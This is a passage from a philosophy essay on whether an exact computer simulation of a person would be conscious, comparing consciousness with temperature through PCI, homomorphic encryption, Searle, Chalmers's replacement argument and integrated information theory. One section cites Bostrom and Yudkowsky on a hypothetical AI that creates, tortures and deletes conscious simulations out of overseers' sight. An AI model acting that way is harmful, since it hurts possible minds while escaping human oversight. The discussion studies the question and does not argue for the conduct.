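Rahman could leave temperature out of his program because he could recover it afterwards from 864 velocities with a short formula. Answer (c) includes the premise that someone could likewise recover Anna's consciousness from the record of her particles. They would need a formula for consciousness, a reason to trust it, and enough time to apply it.

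### Finding the squares

The commenter mtraven, who gave the example of squares under Yudkowsky's essay, thought that finding squares in a simulation would take about as much computing power as the human visual system has.

If the squares are made of single atoms, a much simpler method will do. Four points, taken in order, are the corners of a square if the four sides are equal and both diagonals are √2 times as long as a side. There are about 23 billion ways to choose four atoms out of 864, and an ordinary computer could check them all in minutes. Finding a square made of pencils is still a geometry problem, but it would take more work, because the program would first have to find the pencils and somebody would have to decide how crooked a pencil may be.

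So a record can contain a fact without listing it. But squares are defined by distances, which can be calculated from the positions in the record. Similarly, the formula for temperature needs only masses and velocities. Someone looking for pain in Anna's record wouldn't know what to calculate. They could find nerve fibres firing much as they would find squares, but they would still need a rule connecting the firing to the pain.

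### Thermometers that disagreed

People measured temperature long before they knew what it was, so perhaps they could measure consciousness before understanding it. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) is the standard account of how they managed it and why it was hard. A thermometer measures temperature indirectly, through something such as the height of a column of mercury. To convert the height to a temperature, one has to know how the two are related, but finding that out means comparing heights with known temperatures, which takes a thermometer.

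This mattered in practice because thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings. Suppose we mark each thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water and divide the space between into 100 equal degrees. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. We can't tell which liquid expands evenly with temperature unless we already have a thermometer we trust.

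In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C, but air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. The air thermometer was therefore more consistent than its rivals, which matters because a quantity can't have several incompatible values in the same situation. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that this consistency didn't prove the air thermometer correct.

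### The same problem with consciousness

Psychologists often measure consciousness with the Perceptual Awareness Scale. A shape flashes on a screen, and a participant reports "no experience", a "brief glimpse", an "almost clear image" or a "clear image". Volunteers came up with these categories, so they presumably understood them.

The philosopher Matthias Michel doubts that the scale measures how conscious people are of what they see. In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, he argues that someone who reports an almost clear image might be only partly conscious of a sharp shape, or fully conscious of a blurry one. He calls the difficulty of knowing whether a procedure measures the intended quantity or some other one a problem of coordination. With a thermometer, one has to check at least that the readings follow temperature and not, say, the object's colour.

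*No validity without a theory* (2021) replies that Michel's criticism depends on theoretical assumptions that the scale's supporters probably don't share. Unlike Michel, the neurologist Melanie Boly counts the scale among the measures that people's own reports have rigorously validated (*Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, 2026). But Michel asks what those reports are about, and more reports of the same kind won't answer that.

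Michel, in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, doesn't think the problem is hopeless. He uses the history of the thermoscope, an early instrument that showed whether something was getting hotter or colder, to answer some sceptics who say that introspection is our only way of detecting consciousness, so we have nothing to check it against. Scientists first checked thermoscopes against their own sense of touch, although they knew that touch was unreliable. For example, lukewarm water feels cold to a warmed hand and hot to a chilled one, but it can't be both. Thermoscope readings matched touch in ordinary cases and avoided this contradiction, so the thermoscope was the better instrument, even though scientists had used touch to test it.

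Michel thinks psychologists can do the same with two imperfect signs of consciousness. One is how well people perform a visual task, because someone who sees a thing better is more likely to be conscious of it. The other is what people say they see, because they can usually tell whether they see something. The two signs conflict in blindsight, where people with damage to the visual part of the brain guess correctly about things they insist they can't see. A procedure that agrees with performance in ordinary cases and with the person's report in blindsight is a better measure of consciousness than performance alone.

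Researchers can also correct particular errors. In an experiment by Stephen Fleming and Raymond Dolan, people judged whether a string of letters was a word and then bet either £5 or 50p that they were right. A low bet might mean that they hadn't consciously seen the letters, or only that they hated losing money. Fleming and Dolan modelled how someone who hated losing would bet, and the results fitted the model. They could then estimate how much the dislike of losing affected each person's bets.

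Michel claims only that scientists can calibrate measures of consciousness, not that they have finished. *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (2025) argues that his answer doesn't resolve the sceptics' main worries, and proposes looking for regularities in nature that consciousness would best explain. Michel seems right that scientists can make progress even if their reasoning starts out circular. But his method assumes that people are conscious and can usually tell what they are conscious of. We can't assume this about a computer when the question is whether it is conscious.

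### The nearest thing to a thermometer

The perturbational complexity index, or PCI, can be measured without the person doing or saying anything. Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced it in 2013. They held a magnetic coil against the head, sent a brief pulse into the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and recorded the response through electrodes on the scalp. They repeated this many times and averaged the results to estimate which patches of cortex had responded, and when.

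They put the answer into a grid with a row for each patch and a column for each moment, writing 1 where there was a statistically significant response and 0 elsewhere. Then they compressed the grid, much as a computer makes a zip file, and calculated

PCI = c log₂ L / (L H)

Here c is the number of distinct patterns that the compression method finds, L is the number of cells in the grid, and H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) corrects for the proportion p of 1s. A random grid scores about 1 and a very repetitive one near 0. In dreamless sleep, the response to the pulse tends to stay in one place or to be much the same everywhere, so the grid compresses well. When someone is awake, different areas respond in different ways at different times, so the grid is harder to compress.

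In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested the index on 150 people: 102 healthy volunteers and 48 patients with brain injuries who were awake and could communicate. They tested some of the volunteers awake and others asleep or under anaesthetics, and asked them on waking whether they had experienced anything. People under ketamine can be unresponsive but describe vivid dreams afterwards. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious cases from the unconscious ones without error.

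The researchers then applied the cut-off to patients who couldn't tell them anything. Of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show faint and inconsistent signs of awareness, 36 scored above it. Nine of 43 patients in a vegetative state, who show no such signs, also scored above it. In a 2024 study by Casarotto and colleagues, all 40 minimally conscious patients scored above the cut-off, although some had resting brain waves more typical of a vegetative state.

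The nine vegetative patients may well have been conscious. Nobody could ask them, but they had human brains, and the index had worked on every person who could answer. It's harder to extend the index even to other animals. Some researchers make a similar inference about animals from trace conditioning, which means learning to connect two events with a gap between them. People seem to need consciousness for this, so these researchers infer that animals capable of it are conscious. Schwitzgebel, in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, thinks Michel has convincingly challenged the assumptions behind this kind of reasoning.

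One could calculate a PCI for Anna's simulation by adding a simulated coil and electrodes. If known physics reproduces her behaviour, the score should match the real Anna's and be above 0.31 when she is awake. We would learn that her simulated brain was in the kind of state in which people report experiences. But the cut-off is only as reliable as the reports used to set it, and anyone who doubts that the computer is conscious already expects it to produce the same reports as Anna.

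In 2020 Jennifer Goldman and colleagues did something like this with a much cruder model, with a few averaged equations for each region of a human brain. They simulated the magnetic pulse and calculated the index. Their values matched those from people awake and asleep, but hardly anyone would conclude from this that the model was conscious.

Somebody could instead send a pulse into the computer's chips and record the voltages. This would also give a number, but the cut-off of 0.31 is for human brains, and we have no chips known to be conscious from which to work out a cut-off for chips. Thermometry had a similar problem above 357°C, where mercury boils. The potter Josiah Wedgwood estimated the heat of his kilns from how much pieces of clay shrank, and his figures were much too high. Chang argues that the methods of Wedgwood's critics were as poorly founded as Wedgwood's, and that their main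 advantage was that they agreed with one another. There isn't even that kind of agreement for computers. Integrated information, the quantity that inspired the index, has been proposed as a measure of consciousness in any physical system, but many researchers reject it.

### A mind that nobody could decrypt

Even someone with the right formula might be unable to use it. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without unscrambling it. Suppose you want a stranger to add 5 and 7 without learning either number. You add a secret 1,000 to the first and a secret 2,300 to the second. The stranger adds 1,005 to 2,307 and gives you 3,312, and you subtract 3,300 to get 12. *Fully* homomorphic encryption, which the computer scientist Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, makes this possible for any computation. Anyone without the key sees only random-looking strings turning into other random-looking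 strings.

In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether simulating your brain under this kind of encryption would still produce your consciousness if the only key were hidden in another galaxy. He credits the thought experiment to his former student Andy Drucker.

Jessica Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, thinks a homomorphically encrypted simulation of a person would probably be conscious, provided that digital computers can be conscious at all. *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (Taylor 2025) first considers the case where the decryption key is kept next to the computer. Taylor imagines a company that uses simulated people as workers and encrypts them, hoping to get the work done without anyone experiencing it. She doubts that encryption would prevent the experience, since the decrypted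 work might even include papers about consciousness.

Now suppose someone moves the key away a centimetre at a time until it is a light-year off. It's hard to believe that any one of these moves would end the workers' experience. If destroying the key then ended it, their experience would have depended on something a light-year away that made no difference to what the computer did.

Once the key is gone, the workers would presumably still know what they were thinking, but even someone who knew the position of every particle in the computer couldn't find out in any reasonable time. At a common level of security, breaking the encryption takes about 2¹²⁸ operations, which would take a computer doing 10¹⁸ operations a second nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Experts generally believe that such encryption can be secure, though nobody has proved it.

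Taylor concludes that minds can know things that nobody could efficiently work out from the physical facts, and she considers three explanations. She finds it least intuitive that the facts about a mind can't be efficiently worked out even from everything that is real. She thinks it more likely that whatever underlies physics can compute more than physics allows, or that reality contains higher-level information missing from a list of particles. Strict physicalism would be false in either of the last two cases.

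One commenter under *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* objected that the same could be true of a rainbow. The air and the light determine how it looks to someone, but working out its exact appearance from the particles might take far too long, and nobody concludes that the appearance isn't physical. Taylor answered that it isn't clear whether the rainbow is that hard to calculate, and that if it is, it raises the same question as the encrypted mind.

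The objection seems right, because how long a calculation takes doesn't affect whether the facts determine the answer. A 600-digit number has only one set of prime factors, even if nobody can find them. So whether the physical facts determine the workers' thoughts is a separate question from how long it would take to work those thoughts out.

Encryption would hide a simulated temperature just as well. If Rahman had encrypted his run, nobody without the key could have added up the atoms' kinetic energies. This isn't puzzling, because the computer itself wasn't at 94.4 K, and anyone could have measured its temperature with an ordinary thermometer. If Taylor is right, though, consciousness would be very different from temperature, because the computer itself would be conscious and nobody could find out by examining it.

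Answer (c) requires only that someone could work out *in principle* that Anna was conscious, and with unlimited time they could try every key. Taylor notes that the full record might also go back to when somebody created the key, but adds that the encrypted computation could have started from a random state, though this is unlikely, so that there was never a key to record. In that case, trying every key would be the only method left.

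Another commenter suggested that an observer could encrypt a simulation of herself and have it examine the encrypted mind. She could do this if the encryption system had a public key, which lets anyone encrypt data but not decrypt it. The simulation's findings would also be encrypted, so she couldn't read them from outside. The commenter later added that the public key might not always be recoverable.

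*Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) uses a simplified version of the same technology to reach the opposite conclusion, that no algorithm can generate experiences indistinguishable from those of a particular typical person. Taylor's argument can't settle this dispute because she assumes that computers can be conscious. Someone who finds her conclusion absurd could take that as a reason to reject the assumption.

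### Making a conscious being by accident

If a computer becomes conscious by simulating a person in enough detail, someone could make a conscious being by accident. Suppose a drug company tested a painkiller by simulating a patient particle by particle. The programmers wouldn't need to write anything about pain, just as Fehder didn't need to write anything about holes in a fluid. If the drug didn't work, the simulated patient would be in pain, and the company would have no formula for detecting it.

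Yudkowsky worried in "Nonperson Predicates", a December 2008 essay, that a powerful AI predicting what people would do might build models of them so detailed that the models were themselves people. It might then create and delete huge numbers of these models while comparing hypotheses.

He didn't think that preventing this required a complete theory of consciousness. A test would be enough if it returned "not a person" only when that was certain, and "don't know" in every other case. A test that always returned "don't know" would be safe but useless, so the difficulty is finding one that clears enough programs for the AI to do its work. This is much easier than building a thermometer for consciousness. We can already clear a pocket calculator, though the test would have to return "don't know" for a particle-by-particle simulation of a person.

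In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of conscious simulations "mind crime". He imagines an AI that creates vast numbers of them to study human psychology, experiments on them and destroys them when they are no longer useful. All of this would happen inside the computer, so people who watched only for harm in the outside world could miss it.

Encryption would make consciousness even easier to miss. A test that examined a program's data would be inconclusive for any encrypted program large enough to contain a mind. The company in Taylor's example could let inspectors examine every chip in its machines, and they would find no sign that anyone was working there.

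## Whether a simulated property is real or only represented

Taylor's encrypted workers are puzzling only if the computer running them is conscious, and the comparison with temperature gives no reason to think it is. A laptop could repeat Rahman's run, but it would warm a carton of milk placed next to it, even though the simulated material is cold.

Heating the simulated argon wouldn't heat the laptop either. Computers usually store a number as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation (2.43 × 10²), but with powers of two. Doubling every atom's velocity would quadruple the simulated temperature to 378 K, but it would only add 1 to the exponent of each stored velocity. The next step of the simulation would take the same amount of arithmetic.

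Taken literally, the comparison suggests that the program only represents Anna's consciousness. Defenders of answer (c) need another reason to accept its last premise, that the computer itself is conscious.

### Storms and fires

In *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, Dennett (1978) imagined answering a sceptic by writing a program for pain. He compared this to simulating a hurricane, which meteorologists can do well, though nobody expects to get wet standing near the computer. This isn't a defect, because a simulation doesn't have to be indistinguishable from what it simulates. Dennett thought that no program could satisfy everything people believe about pain, since those beliefs contradict one another. But he thought a robot could in principle embody a good scientific theory of pain, if anyone found one.

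*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) uses similar examples to argue that programs don't produce minds. Searle points out that nobody expects a simulated five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to drench us, and asks why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. He says the same about love and pain, and thinks people who expect a simulated pain to hurt are confusing simulation with duplication.

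Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" is best known for a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules, written in English, for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because the man runs the program and still doesn't understand Chinese.

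Searle considers a reply close to Nick's view, that the program could simulate every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He answers by imagining the man operating a system of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse and instructions about which valves to open. The right answers come out, but Searle thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He argues that the pipes copy the pattern of the firings but lack the brain's power to produce mental states. He compares this power to lactation and photosynthesis, since nobody expects to get milk or sugar by running a program. He accepts that brains are machines and that Martians with a different chemistry might also think, so he doesn't restrict the power to human brains.

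The storm and the milk show that simulating a thing doesn't generally produce it, but there are exceptions. Dennett later gave the example of a simulated mathematician. If the program worked well, it would print proofs, and nobody would complain that these were only representations of proofs. He also thought that a brain produces control of a body, and that control is more like a proof than like milk, because a program that simulates controlling a robot's arm can really control one.

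We know that milk has to contain certain chemicals, but we don't know what pain has to contain. That is a good reason to agree with Reichert's *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI* that the rainstorm doesn't count against conscious machines. But Dennett's example doesn't show that machines can be conscious. Pain helps Anna control an arm, and the dispute is over whether there is more to pain than what it does.

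### Who gets wet

In Hofstadter's (1981) dialogue *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, three students argue about a simulated hurricane. Sandy, a philosophy student, says it is unfair to look for rain on the machine room floor, because a detailed enough program could include people on the ground who would experience the wind and rain just as we do. Chris, a physics student, insists that a simulated hurricane isn't wet, however wet it seems to simulated people.

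Sandy replies that one has to know how to look. A radio operator who hears Morse code can tell there is a person at the other end only after decoding the beeps, and someone who decoded the computer's memory would likewise find the flood. Pat, who studies biology, points out that the radio operator is listening to a real person in Fiji or somewhere, while the program has no real storm behind it and contains only the shadow of one.

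Sandy is right that the computer's owner is the wrong person to ask whether a simulated storm is real. Simulated argon can cool a simulated carton of milk, though not a real one. But Sandy has to assume that the simulated people feel something, and a program can record that simulated rain has landed on simulated skin whether or not anyone feels it. If the simulated people are conscious, the storm may be as real to them as our storms are to us, but the storm isn't evidence that they are conscious.

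Sandy eventually admits that it is "pretty silly" to call a simulated hurricane a hurricane, but argues that thought is different. Several billion human brains all think despite their physical differences, so Sandy concludes that thinking must depend on an abstract pattern and that anything else with that pattern would think too. This conclusion is premature, because hurricanes also differ from one another and share an abstract pattern, yet they all consist of moving air, just as all those brains consist of nerve cells.

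### What the simulated argon lacks

Someone could object that the simulated argon does have a temperature, in an abstract sense. The program assigns an energy to every possible state of the atoms, so one can calculate the entropy of the simulated states and apply the general definition of temperature, which still gives 94.4 K. Inside the simulation, this number also behaves as a temperature should, because simulated energy passes from a gas with a higher number to one with a lower number.

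The simulated argon lacks energy. Rahman's atoms would have had a total kinetic energy of 1.69 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules if they had been real. The electric charge that stores a single bit in a laptop's memory has hundreds of times as much. When a simulated atom slows down, some of these charges change, but the laptop doesn't lose the energy that the atom is supposed to have lost. The simulated argon therefore has no energy to exchange with the milk. In the ordinary definition of temperature, E is energy that a body can gain or lose, while in the abstract version it can be any number that plays a similar part in the equations.

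Programmers use the abstract version of temperature to solve problems such as planning delivery routes. In a method called simulated annealing, a program treats the length of a route as if it were an energy. It makes random changes to the route and sometimes accepts a longer one, but does so less often as it lowers a "temperature" measured in kilometres. The mathematics comes from the physics of cooling metals, but this temperature doesn't measure how warm anything is.

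An engineer could connect the simulated argon to the outside world by attaching a metal plate and a refrigerator to the laptop. The program would keep the plate at whatever temperature it calculates for the argon, and the heat that the plate absorbs would be fed back into the simulation as a number. The plate would then freeze the milk, and the simulated argon would warm up as real argon would. But the refrigerator would be doing the cooling, and the laptop would be no colder than before.

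A loudspeaker would likewise let the simulated Anna say "it hurts" aloud, but that wouldn't show that the computer was in pain, even if pain is what makes the real Anna say it. An electronic computer needs its transistors, but a machine made of gears can give the same outputs without any. In the same way, pain could cause the real Anna's words while something else caused the same words in the computer.

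### Organisational invariants

*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) offers a general test for whether a simulation has a property or only represents it. Chalmers starts from a system's *causal topology*, the pattern in which its parts affect one another, regardless of what the parts are made of or how they produce their effects. A property is an organisational invariant if every change that preserves this pattern also preserves the property. Such changes include moving the system, stretching it, replacing a nerve cell with a chip that responds to the same inputs with the same outputs, and replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one.

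Most properties can be lost even when the pattern of interactions among a thing's parts stays the same. A plane on the ground can have the same pattern as it had in the air, but it isn't flying. If someone gradually replaced the parts of a stomach with pieces of metal that interacted in the same way, at some point it would stop digesting food. A tube of toothpaste stops being one if someone replaces the toothpaste with peanut butter.

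A suitably designed simulation has the causal topology of the thing it simulates, so it has all of that thing's organisational invariants and only represents its other properties. Chalmers puts temperature with hurricanes and digestion among the properties that a simulation only represents, because he thinks specific physical elements play a defining role in them. That reason doesn't quite fit temperature, because radiation and atomic nuclei can have a temperature as well as gases. But he is right that temperature isn't an organisational invariant. Suppose we double the mass of every atom in Rahman's argon and also double every force. Each atom accelerates exactly as before, so it follows the same path at the same speed. The pattern of interactions is unchanged, but the kinetic energy doubles, and so the temperature doubles to 188.8 K.

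So a property can occur in very different materials without being an organisational invariant. This weakens one defence of answer (c), which is that a brain and a computer might share a pain just as a gas, a diamond and a set of nuclei can share a temperature. The gas, the diamond and the nuclei share a temperature because they all have energy that they can pass to one another, whereas a brain and a computer running Anna's program share at most a pattern.

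| Property | What it requires | Does a simulation have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Resistance to being pushed | No. A simulated lorry adds nothing to the weight of the computer. |
| Temperature | Energy that the system can gain or lose | No |
| Being a hurricane | Moving air | No |
| Being a calculation | Steps that lead reliably from the question to the answer | Yes |
| Being a chess game | A sequence of moves that follows the rules | Yes |
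| Consciousness | Disputed | Disputed |

People can play chess with wooden pieces, on a screen, by post, or in their heads. If a program simulated two grandmasters playing at a board, their moves would make up a real game that other players could study. Likewise, a program that simulates a pocket calculator adding 5 and 7 really does add them.

We can't use chess or arithmetic to find out whether a simulation has a mind. Someone could argue that a real game needs players who want to win, or that real calculation needs understanding. Hofstadter's character Pat says something like this about cash registers, which get the right answers without understanding anything. On that view, we would have to know whether the simulation has a mind before we could say that it really plays chess or calculates. If neither activity requires a mind, the examples show only that some properties survive simulation.

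Stephen's other example, the "fiveness" of five billiard balls, does better than temperature. Chalmers thinks each part in the pattern should normally correspond to a separate region of the machine. A computer that simulated five balls this way would need five such regions, so the fiveness would be real.

### Replacing a brain cell by cell

Chalmers thinks that consciousness belongs with calculation and chess. His main argument, in Chalmers (1995), *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, imagines a surgeon replacing a brain bit by bit. It has two versions, and the first goes like this:

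1. Suppose that consciousness isn't an organisational invariant. Then there could be a robot with chips in place of nerve cells that had exactly the same organisation as a conscious person but no experience.
2. A surgeon could turn the person into the robot by replacing one cell at a time with a chip that does the same job. The organisation would stay the same throughout, and so would everything the person was disposed to do.
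3. Somewhere along the way, the person's experience would have to vanish suddenly or fade out.
4. It is very unlikely to vanish suddenly. Replacing one cell, or even a few molecules, would have to switch off a whole field of experience, and no known law of nature has a jump like that in it.
5. If it faded, there would be somebody in the middle who was rational and attentive but wrong about nearly all of his own experiences.
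6. That is very unlikely too.
7. So the robot is probably conscious.

Chalmers calls the person in the middle Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only tepid pink and murky brown. He complains of a throbbing headache when he has only the mildest twinge. His reasoning works exactly as it did before the surgery, yet he can't find out what his experience is like.

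This version doesn't show that the robot's experiences are like ours, since red might turn gradually into blue without making anybody wrong about how vivid it was. The second version is meant to rule this out. If a person sees red where the robot sees blue, then as the surgeon replaces the brain 10% at a time, the experiences at some two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably. Suppose the surgeon takes the circuit that differs between those two stages and installs the silicon version beside the original, with a switch that puts either one in control. Flipping the switch would change the person's experience from red to blue, and flipping it repeatedly would make the colours alternate. But the organisation would be the same in both positions, so the person would never notice or remark on the change, even while paying full attention. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than the case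 of Joe.

Chalmers acknowledges that neither version is a proof. Both are meant to show how much someone has to accept to deny that consciousness is an organisational invariant. He also concedes a few gaps. For example, the switch wouldn't work if the robot ran much faster or slower than a brain, and the argument doesn't rule out differences too slight to notice, such as between two similar shades of red.

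### Objections to the argument

Searle thought there was another possibility: as the chips replaced your brain, you might find yourself going blind and want to cry out, but hear your own voice say, beyond your control, that you saw a red object. You would know what you were experiencing but be unable to report it. Chalmers's reply seems right. He argues that nothing in your head could be producing these new thoughts, because the remaining nerve cells are doing exactly what they did before and Searle doesn't think the chips are thinking. Unless thoughts can be independent of everything that happens in the head, you couldn't be having them.

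Some patients with brain damage are blind but insist that they can see, so people really can be wrong about their experience in the way that Joe is supposed to be. Chalmers replies that something has gone wrong with how these patients form beliefs, whereas Joe's reasoning is in perfect order. Others compare the argument to the old trick of proving that one grain of sand is a heap by removing grains one at a time. But Chalmers allows for in-between cases, and he objects to them because the people in them would be so badly mistaken about their own experience.

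Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, rejects the argument's weakest claim, that it would be absurd for introspection to miss a real change in experience in such a case. By stipulation, the rest of the brain receives the same signals whichever way the switch is set. If noticing something depends on those signals, the person will notice nothing, whatever happens to the experience. A commenter defended Chalmers by saying that he claimed to have found only something extremely odd, not a contradiction. Dietrich (1998) also argues that the dancing qualia version fails, and that no one can close the gap in it.

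How odd it would be for experience to change without our noticing depends on why we trust introspection. People normally notice large changes in their experience, but in every case we know of, their nerve cells were also behaving differently after the change. We have never replaced the material while keeping the cells' behaviour the same. Our evidence therefore fits equally well with the view that experience follows organisation in any material and the view that it does so only in nerve cells. Chalmers replies that if material mattered, our experiences might be changing back and forth unnoticed now, because the molecules in our brains are constantly replaced. This doesn't worry anyone who thinks that experience depends on living cells, since a nerve cell with new molecules is still a living cell.

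In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen answers the argument by appealing to the vagueness of consciousness. If consciousness can have borderline cases, as Schwitzgebel thinks, and depends on the activity of many nerve cells taken as a whole, then Joe's experience needn't become paler as the surgeon works. It might instead become indeterminate whether he has experiences at all, and he would never definitely see pink while sincerely calling it red. This answer depends on whether the idea of a borderline experience is sound.

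Another objection is that Chalmers assumes a chip could do everything a nerve cell does, although real cells also have a metabolism and exchange many chemicals. He replies that if no chip can do all this, then no silicon robot has a person's organisation, but that would not make his principle false, because it only covers systems with that organisation. Mogensen likewise notes that the principle is compatible with a world in which only things made of nerve cells or something similar can be conscious. So one could accept the principle and still reject answer (c).

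Chalmers's argument has no counterpart for temperature. If we replaced the atoms in a flask of cold argon, one by one, with memory cells that represent them, the flask would contain less and less argon, and eventually nothing in it would be at 94.4 K. Nobody would find this paradoxical, because the argument relies on conscious beings' knowledge of their own condition, and a gas has no such knowledge that could turn out to be mistaken. Chalmers's conclusion also concerns only our laws of nature, so it doesn't support the premise that no physical duplicate of Anna could lack consciousness.

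*Only Physics Computes*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues from simplicity instead. Once we know how brains work out which feelings to report, we can ask which of the systems that do this really have the feelings. The post assumes that computation happens only in ordinary physics, which rules out a complicated rule for which systems have them. The simplest rule is that every system that computes a feeling has it. A rule that depended on the surrounding gravity or temperature would also be simple, but the post dismisses such rules as silly and arbitrary. A commenter asked what it means for a feeling to be computed, and suggested that a change of material might swap one feeling for another. This is a good question because the rule is simple only if there is a simple way to say which systems compute feelings.

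### From chips to a program

Even if the robot is conscious, the computer that runs Anna's program might not be. The robot has a separate chip for every nerve cell, and the chips act directly on one another. The computer might have a few processors that fetch each number from memory, update it and put it back.

Chalmers extends the argument to cover this by replacing the chips with tiny demons that each do the work of one nerve cell. One demon then takes over its neighbour's work and keeps notes, and this continues until a single demon runs everything by changing marks on slips of paper. Chalmers argues that it would not be plausible for the experience to fade or change at any point. He thinks the experience would belong to the whole system, as understanding does in the Chinese room, and the demon would not be aware of it.

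This requires that the demon and the slips still have the organisation of a brain. Chalmers says that a system has the organisation a program describes if its parts match the program's parts and its states reliably lead to one another as the program's states do. This has to hold for every state the system could be in, including those that never occur. By this definition, Searle's wall can't count as running a word processor, as Searle had claimed it could under a suitable interpretation. A program with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and the wall would have to go to the right next state from every one of them, as a computer running the program does.

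Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, denies that computation can ever be enough. He thinks a computer can simulate a mind's causal structure but can't implement it, because that structure may be dynamic, like the structure that makes a plane fly. Chalmers replies that Harnad hasn't dealt with the replacement argument, which is about what the person could notice from the inside, not what an observer could detect. But that argument starts with chips that physically replace nerve cells, so it supports the demon's case only if taking over a neighbour's work preserves the organisation, and some theories of consciousness deny this. Others deny that consciousness is an organisational invariant at all. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, for instance, hold that only living things are conscious.

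Anna's program can therefore make any computer that runs it conscious only if consciousness is an organisational invariant and the computer has the relevant organisation. Somebody who thinks that all matter has some experience could say that the chips are conscious anyway, but then they would be conscious whatever program they ran, and the experience wouldn't be Anna's. Temperature isn't an organisational invariant, so anyone who accepts Nick's sentence as he wrote it must hold that consciousness is unlike temperature in this respect and more like a calculation. Those who would rather keep Stephen's comparison can give up the last premise of answer (c) and say that Anna is conscious and the computer only represents her as conscious.

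## Theories on which an exact simulation would not be conscious

Several theories imply that Anna is conscious and that a computer running an exact simulation of her would not be. Their supporters can accept that the simulated Anna would say and do everything the real one might. According to integrated information theory, the computer would have the wrong causal structure, while biological naturalists such as Seth hold that it would not be conscious because it would not be alive.

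### What Phi measures

Integrated information theory assigns a number, phi, to any group of interacting parts. Phi measures how much more the group as a whole constrains its own past and future states than its parts would separately.

For example, two switches, A and B, might change in step with a clock, each taking the state the other had at the previous tick. If A is on and B is off, then at the next tick A will certainly be off and B on. If we cut the connection from A to B and feed B random noise instead, A still takes the correct state, but B does so only half the time, so the probability that both are correct falls from 1 to ½. A simplified version of the theory's calculation counts this as a loss of 1 bit. Cutting both connections would lose 2 bits. The theory uses the cut that loses least, so the pair scores 1. If each switch kept its own state at every tick, separating them would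 lose nothing, and the pair would score zero.

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, derive Phi from five claims about experience that they consider self-evident. One is that every experience is unified. For example, seeing the word "HONEYMOON" is not an experience of "HONEY" plus a separate experience of "MOON". So they look for physical systems that are also unified, meaning that any cut would change their causal powers. They conclude that an experience is identical to the causal structure of the group of elements with the highest Phi. In their theory, the value of Phi is the amount of consciousness, and the details of the structure determine whether the experience is a toothache or the taste of a lemon.

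The theory explains why people who lose most of their cerebellum, at the back of the head, don't report being any less conscious, even though it has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells. The cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, so cutting it up would make little difference and its Phi should be low. The cortex has fewer cells, but they are much more interconnected.

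Phi depends on what a system's parts could do as well as on what they are doing. Tononi and Koch therefore think a cortex with hardly any cells firing could still be conscious, because the silent cells could have fired and their silence affects what happens next. If a drug disabled those cells, they would no longer contribute, although their activity would look the same. The general definition of temperature likewise refers to states that the gas isn't in.

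### Why a simulated Phi doesn't count

Someone could calculate a high Phi for Anna's simulated brain, just as Rahman calculated 94.4 K for his simulated argon. Tononi and Koch don't think this would make the computer conscious. They compare consciousness with mass, which bends space-time. A computer can simulate a giant star in detail, but space-time around the computer doesn't bend as it would around the star.

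The computer also has causal powers of its own, and its real Phi depends on them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that the theory requires physical integration, not just functional integration. Applying the theory to a computer therefore means examining how its transistors affect one another. The program matters only through the states it puts them in.

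Tononi and Koch suspect that a digital computer would break up into many tiny groups with low Phi, because each transistor is directly connected to only a few others. Each group might have a minute experience lasting about one tick of the computer's clock, but none of these experiences would be Anna's. They think a silicon machine might one day approach our level of consciousness if engineers connected its physical parts like nerve cells instead of simulating the cells in software.

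### Four gates and a computer that imitates them

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues tested this suspicion in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), using systems small enough to analyse. Their simplest case, also described in *Only what exists can cause* (2022), starts with four logic gates, P, Q, R and S. Each is on or off, and its next state depends on the current states of gates in the group. The group has a Phi above zero, so on this theory it is conscious to some tiny degree.

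A second system, a basic computer with 117 gates, simulates the first. It stores its instructions in memory, as a laptop does, and uses them to work out what P, Q, R and S would do next. It is always right, but the computer as a whole has a Phi of zero.

There are about 8 × 10³⁴ ways to divide 117 gates into two groups, far too many to check one by one. But finding one cut that changes nothing is enough to show that Phi is zero. If a clock drives the rest of a computer and nothing drives the clock, we can cut every connection leading back to the clock without changing anything, because there are none. The gates P, Q, R and S cannot be divided into two groups with connections running only one way between them.

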